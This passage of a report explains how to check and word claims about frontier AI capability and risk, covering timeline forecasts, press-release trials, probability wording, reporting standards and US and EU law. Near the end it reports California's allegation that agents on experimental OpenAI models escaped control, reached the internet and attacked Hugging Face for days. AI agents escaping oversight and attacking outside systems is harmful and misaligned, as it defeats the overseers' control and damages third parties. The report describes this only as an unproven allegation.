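With the same share, METR's full range gives about 1.2 to 2.4. In June, Anthropic had described AI's effect as well short of a doubling. Four months later, outsiders with unusual access estimated an effect that was, if anything, higher. That would be surprising if Anthropic had been exaggerating, though its models had also improved in the meantime.

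Readers can't check METR's estimate the way cryptographers could check the attack on HAWK. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An official who relies on the estimate is therefore trusting METR's judgement, which is better than having only the company's word.

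In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed publishing regular figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. If several groups separately reached similar estimates, an outsider would have much less need to trust any one of them.

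### What the forecasters changed, and why

METR's estimate soon led others to change their forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, doesn't sell an AI model, but its reputation depends partly on that scenario. It had moved its forecast dates later during 2025, then began moving them earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* announced a much larger change in November. The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date that month, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'*. The Forecasting Research Institute had published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

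| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | An AI company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | Even odds before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | The same | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
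| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April and May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens in this century | Median expert 2050, median superforecaster 2047 |

These dates answer different questions. Research at an AI company is a single occupation, while the panel's milestone covers law, accounting, management and every other mainly non-physical job. The panel also answered about six months before METR's assessment. Still, a gap of about 20 years is too large for the wording alone to explain. The AI Futures Project expects AI researchers to speed up everything that follows, and the typical panel member evidently expects a much smaller speedup.

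A forecast may change because of new evidence, a new method or a new judgement. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave all three kinds of reason. They added data on new models and switched to a revised version of METR's measurements, and Kokotajlo lowered from three years to one the time horizon he thought an automated programmer would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the group changed its method in August. The group now preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and project that figure's growth forward, but its forecast dates barely moved.

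The November revision rests mainly on METR's estimate for one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to affect the main conclusions. If Sentinel relied on the same estimate, the two revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The November forecast is unusually useful to anyone keeping a record because they can score it soon.

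### Ordinary shortening

People can distort a claim without meaning to. For example, a researcher names a test after the ability it is meant to measure, a colleague mentions the ability but not the test, and a reporter short of space leaves out the conditions. Thais traces much AI hype to research habits like these, including poor benchmarks and neglect of uncertainty, and describes how laboratories, funders and the media then reinforce one another's views of AI. Thais thinks some distortion is deliberate, however, and gives the example of the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on a well-known image-recognition test to support its marketing.

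If ordinary shortening explains an error, the original statement should be accurate, and retellings should become less accurate the further they are from it. Some errors should make claims too strong and others too weak, and people with nothing to gain should make them too. The encryption story of November 2026 fits this pattern well, because alarming and reassuring articles both left out conditions.

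An aide can test whether shortening alone explains the distortions by collecting ten distorted retellings and counting how many favour the original speaker. If each was equally likely to go either way, nine or more would favour the speaker only about 1% of the time, so a result like that would suggest another cause. The retellings have to be independent, though, since nine articles copied from one press release count as one case.

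### Why the famous cases mislead

People who argue about AI hype tend to cite the same examples, such as the Erdős posts, the forecast that AI would write 90% of code, or the confusion over o3's FrontierMath score. These became famous because something seemed to go wrong. Few people remember Mythos Preview's CyberGym score, because the claim was precise and nobody had to retract it.

Judging by famous claims can give a badly wrong impression of how often claims fail. Suppose companies make 100 claims and 10 are false. If half of the false ones become famous and only one in 20 of the true ones does, about five false claims and four or five true ones will be famous. Someone who knows only those will think companies are wrong about half the time, when the real rate is one in ten. The same effect makes sceptics look less accurate than they are, since people remember their worst predictions that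 AI would hit a wall and forget their dull corrections that turned out to be right. The cases in this section are also well known, so they aren't suitable for estimating how often any group is wrong.

Warnings are especially hard to score, because a warning that people act on may prevent the harm it describes. Boasts can help make themselves true. If Hamel and Zanini are right that bold claims helped justify the spending boom, those claims also helped fund the computers that made later models better.

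The simplest solution is to split a warning into a claim about what a model can do and a forecast about what people will do with it. Testers can check the claim with the model's safeguards off, as Anthropic did in its virus-protocol trial. The forecast should count as undecided if someone took the action the warning called for. Similarly, if governments or companies deliberately slow AI development in 2027, the AI Futures Project's November forecast will lapse without being right or wrong.

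This rule would let people who give warnings take credit for every disaster that doesn't happen, unless they say in advance which action would be enough to prevent the harm and where the harm should appear if nobody takes that action. A legislator can ask them for both. If the warning concerns models without safeguards, for example, the harm should appear first among users of open-weight models, who can often remove the safeguards. Years of wide use of those models without that harm would count against the warning, even if every large company had followed the advice.

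## Reporting a capability so that its limits survive

An aide who has checked a claim usually has to rewrite it for someone with less time. Anthropic's finding on Mythos Preview and AI research is good practice because it contains two numbers that people easily confuse.

### One finding at three lengths

The company reported in April 2026 that technical staff felt about four times as productive with the model as without AI. But it also reported that overall research progress had less than doubled, which was below its threshold for AI research.

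The fourfold productivity figure came from a different survey than the one of 18 staff described earlier, and Anthropic did not publish how many people answered it. "Eighteen staff say they are four times as productive" would therefore combine one survey's sample size with the other's result.

A headline could read:

> Mythos speeds up Anthropic's AI research less than twofold, company estimates

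A brief for an official, in 50 words:

Anthropic staff estimate that Claude Mythos Preview makes them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company estimates that the gain in overall research progress is less than twofold. It judges that Mythos cannot replace its researchers or double the pace of AI progress, but it is less confident of this than it was for earlier models.

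An answer aloud, in two sentences:

Anthropic estimated in April that Mythos Preview makes its research less than twice as fast, although staff feel about four times as productive with it as without AI. The company thinks the model can't yet replace its researchers or double the pace of AI progress, but is less sure of this than it was about any earlier model.

| Part | Headline | Brief and oral answer |
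|---|---|---|
| System | Drops "Preview", since only one Mythos existed in April | Full name |
| Task | AI research at Anthropic | The same |
| Conditions | Only "company estimates" | "Staff estimate" or "staff feel"; both drop the wide spread of answers, because the official's decision doesn't turn on the fourfold figure |
| Comparison | Drops it, because "less than twofold" is true without it | No AI |
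| Result | Drops the fourfold figure, which misleads without its baseline | Both figures |
| Conclusion | Drops it, because few people act on a threshold they read about in a headline | Threshold not crossed, with less confidence than before |

The headline can omit its baseline because its figure is an upper limit. If research with Mythos Preview is less than twice as fast as research with no AI, it is also less than twice as fast as research with last year's model, unless that model slowed people down. "Four times as productive" needs its baseline, because a reader who took it as a comparison with last year's model would be badly wrong. A writer with room for one number should choose the one that stays true even if readers assume the wrong baseline.

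All three versions leave out that Anthropic's progress had sped up, a change the company credited to human research. The omission is safe for an official who wants to know what the model does, but one who wants to know how fast AI is advancing needs this information in the first sentence. The headline and the brief also need a date, because Anthropic has released stronger models since.

### A trial of more careful press releases

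The British study of health news could not show whether better press releases would lead to better stories. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 312 releases from nine UK press offices.

The press offices sent in their releases just before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" where a study had found only a correlation. For the second, they suggested adding a plain statement about cause and effect, for example that an observational study could not show that wine caused the extra cancers. The third group got both suggestions, and the control group got only a trivial synonym change. Press officers could reject the suggestions. Two researchers who didn't know which group each release was in then coded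 2,257 news stories.

Suggesting better wording had a small effect in the randomised comparison. When the team had suggested wording, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% otherwise. The figures for the stories' opening claims were 62% and 60%, and 15% and 10% of stories included a statement about cause and effect. These last two differences could easily be due to chance.

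One reason is that the press offices had already become more careful by the time the trial began. Among releases on observational studies, 82% of those that received no suggestion made suitably cautious main claims, compared with 91% of those that received one, so reporters in the different groups read very similar releases.

Adams and colleagues also compared releases by their final wording, regardless of group, and found much larger gaps. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, and 32% when it didn't. For main claims, the figures were 67% and 39%. A statement about cause and effect appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one, and in under 1% when it didn't. This comparison no longer relies on random assignment, so other differences could affect the results. For example, an office that writes careful releases may also deal with careful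 reporters.

For the statements about cause and effect, a rough calculation brings the two results together. The suggestions raised the share of releases with such a statement from 17% to 40%, or 23 points, and the share of stories with one by 5 points:

5 / 23 ≈ 0.22

That is close to the 20% in the second comparison, but the 5-point gap may be due to chance, so the agreement could be too.

The team detected no loss of news coverage from cautious wording. With or without suggested wording, 55% of releases made the news. Releases with a statement about cause and effect made the news more often than those without (66% against 52%), but again that comparison was not randomized.

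Even when the press release included the statement, four out of five stories left it out. A limit is therefore safer inside the main claim, where a reporter would have to edit the claim to remove it, than in a later sentence. For example, the limit is harder to drop from "solved 80% of the problems within ten attempts" than from "solved 80% of the problems" followed by a paragraph on method.

The trial dealt with only one kind of limit, the difference between correlation and cause. Adams and colleagues expect the result to extend to other caveats, because reporters seemed to respond to how confident a claim sounded rather than to the study design behind it, but they say this needs confirming. AI companies have even less reason than university press offices to fear that caveats will put reporters off, because their big launches get covered whatever the announcement contains. But reporters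 can quote employees' posts and executives' interviews too, so a careful launch post does little good if a vice-president publishes a stronger version of the claim the same afternoon.

### What people hear in "very likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means more than 90%, "likely" more than 66% and "very unlikely" less than 10%.

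Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from or adapted from the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the scientists meant, and a best guess. Of the 65 people with no guidance, two gave a range for "very likely" that lay wholly above 90%, matching the official meaning. Of another 67 who saw the official table of meanings and could reopen it with a click, four did.

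A table of definitions at the front of a report therefore helps readers very little. Printing the number beside the word each time works better. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. One group saw the words without numbers beside them but had the table, while the other saw the numbers in the text, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, 27% of the first group understood the IPCC's meaning correctly, compared with 40% of the second. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and that adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words.

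So even when they could see the number, 60% of people misread the sentence. Budescu therefore also suggests changing the definitions. His team used American answers to work out the range people ordinarily mean by each phrase, then checked those ranges against British and Australian answers. About 40% of readings fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones.

In every sample, people read the words as closer to 50% than the scientists intended. If people read claims about AI the same way, they will underestimate a capability described as "very likely" and overestimate a danger described as "very unlikely". In April Anthropic described the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons, with its protections in place, as "very low but not negligible", without giving a number. If the company meant 1 in 1,000 and an official took it to mean 1 in 20, neither would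 notice that the official's estimate was 50 times higher than the company's.

The lesson carries over only partly. The participants were members of the public, and officials who read risk assessments for a living might do better. The IPCC also chooses its words to match probability ranges, while an AI developer may have no range in mind. Inventing one would make matters worse. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, which was precise but worthless. A count, such as nine problems solved out of 353, belongs beside the word. If there is only a judgement, a range with the name of whoever made it is more honest than an adjective. If Amodei had written "10% to 30%" after "substantial risk", supposing he meant that, the phrase might have been harder to turn into "likely" in front of the Senate.

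### Standards, testers and expert reports

Careful wording can't restore a condition that a developer never published. To get such conditions published, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. They ask developers to state, among other things, exactly which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were on, how they drew out its best performance and what result would have shown their conclusion to be wrong.

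Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report complied in full or in part. No company met the other seven, which included giving an example question and describing elicitation fully. All three analysts helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that the scoring took judgement, though they showed their assessments to the companies first.

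Leaving out such a detail can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picked one right answer. After OpenAI's report, the test's makers recommended a harder version, in which the model has to find every right answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone who relied on the first result would have thought o3 was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI could hardly have followed the later recommendation, but it could have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

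The lack of human scores in Google DeepMind's report also mattered. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was roughly level with them on the rest, although one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test.

A later proposal, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), would have testers say where readers can find the current, authoritative version of a report. That would help readers of system cards that companies revise after publication.

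STREAM covers how developers report a test but not the quality of the test itself, which outside testers can partly address. In one test for the Mythos Preview card, outside testers gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five insights. Mythos Preview found four, and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to do what Mythos Preview did. They also explained why the result might understate or overstate the model's ability. The model had too little time for experiments, so the result was a lower bound. But the problem had clear goals and quick feedback, which may have made it easier for AI than most research.

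However, Anthropic reported this result in its card without the testers' names beside it. An outside test is most valuable when the testers publish it in their own words and state what the company could veto, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Government institutes can see secret material that private testers can't, but the public often learns of their views only through the company, as with CAISI's praise for the safeguards on Fable 5.

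Joint statements by experts, such as the Cryptography Incident Review Group's in November 2026, give reporters an independent assessment on the day the news breaks. They work best for mathematics, because an expert can check a proof without the company's help. Experts assessing a model's performance in a private test would have to trust the company's data.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. Each step from test to conclusion must be written down, so a critic can attack a weak one. A safety case at NASA would have required someone to defend in writing the claim that a partly eroded O-ring showed a safety factor of three. But the developer writes the case and wants to conclude that the system is safe, so a case that no hostile reader has examined may give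 no more assurance than a system card.

Scientific advisory reports gather evidence from many laboratories and agree on wording, which makes them the best source for an official who needs background, but they age quickly. The latest International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview. The 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy has lasted better because it was mostly about institutions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, credits the California report with the approach behind the state's law. Under that approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check that evidence.

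Few people can write such reports, and companies hire them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie one, now works at Anthropic. A member of Carnegie's advisory group is now at OpenAI. Readers should know about these moves, though neither discredits the work.

### What the law requires

| Rule | What it reaches | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
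| California's SB 53 | Statements in any setting about catastrophic risk from a developer's own leading models | The state's suit against OpenAI cites other laws on its title page |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly the safety documents that developers have to publish | None, with a start date of January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Model reports and answers given to the EU's AI Office, mostly in confidence | Fines possible only since August 2026 |
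| US securities law | Statements to investors in filings, interviews or private pitches | Penalties against small firms |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | Claims to customers | An order against DoNotPay; demands to Anthropic and OpenAI |

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, bars developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Both exaggerating and understating a risk can break the rule. The text makes no exception for interviews or private briefings, though a court would have to decide when an executive's remark counts as the company's statement. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

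The rule is narrower than it sounds, because catastrophic risk means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Weil's post about the Erdős problems falls outside the rule, and a forecast about AI in general, like Amodei's in 2023, probably would too. An analysis for the California Assembly lists amendments that added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions. The amendments also kept assessments of models in internal use out of public view. Developers send summaries to the state's emergency office, which keeps them confidential.

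California's case against OpenAI centres on models in internal use. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed it in San Francisco on Monday 16 November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). Bonta had subpoenaed the company at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

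The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet in July and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs that agents had escaped, although it had assured the public that such tests ran under strict control and constant oversight. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because claims under the unfair competition law can rest on breaches of other statutes.

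California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports for the most powerful models (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned knowingly false or materially misleading statements in or about the documents it required. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Anyone quoting the act should use the amended text, because many summaries describe the June version.

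Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models give the AI Office a report on each model before release, covering the tests and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. They need to publish a summary only if it would help to assess or reduce the risk. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine developers for giving it incorrect or misleading information. This is one of the few rules aimed specifically at what companies tell officials in private. In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime, even in a closed meeting.

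Securities law covers any material claim that could mislead investors, no matter who makes it or where. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of AI. Public companies get some protection for forecasts that come with proper warnings, but that protection does not cover initial public offerings. Executives at a company preparing to go public therefore have a legal as well as a commercial reason to choose their words carefully.

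The FTC polices deceptive claims to consumers. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". It alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed like a human lawyer, which would leave the comparison line of a claim record empty. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the commission was looking into possible consumer-protection violations by both companies. Axios reported later in October that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so writing that "the FTC found that AI companies misled the public" would misreport an inquiry as a finding.

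### What disclosure and legal risk can cost

Publishing a test in full may help someone build a weapon or help a competitor copy a method. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security matters, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Both arrangements let someone check the evidence later, but they don't help an ordinary reader judge it when the report is published.

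Legal risk may also make companies say less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid the subject, especially where their honest view is unpopular. SB 53 partly offsets this by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments with every new leading model. But it doesn't require executives to answer interviewers' questions, and a company can comply with a summary that makes no definite claims. Anthropic published its long and unusually frank card for Mythos Preview three months after the rule took effect, so the law had not stopped that company from discussing risk openly. Scoring the same companies' cards from 2025 and 2026 against STREAM could help show whether the law has made cards vaguer in general.

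Such a comparison would work only until companies started writing their reports to score well. Volkswagen, which McCaslin and colleagues mention as a warning, programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleaner during it. A developer can raise its score without going that far, by choosing an easy test and describing it perfectly, meeting only the criteria that take little work, or picking a weak comparison. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks is also vulnerable to weak comparisons. Inspectors could make this harder by asking for the full file on one test of their own choosing after the card is published.
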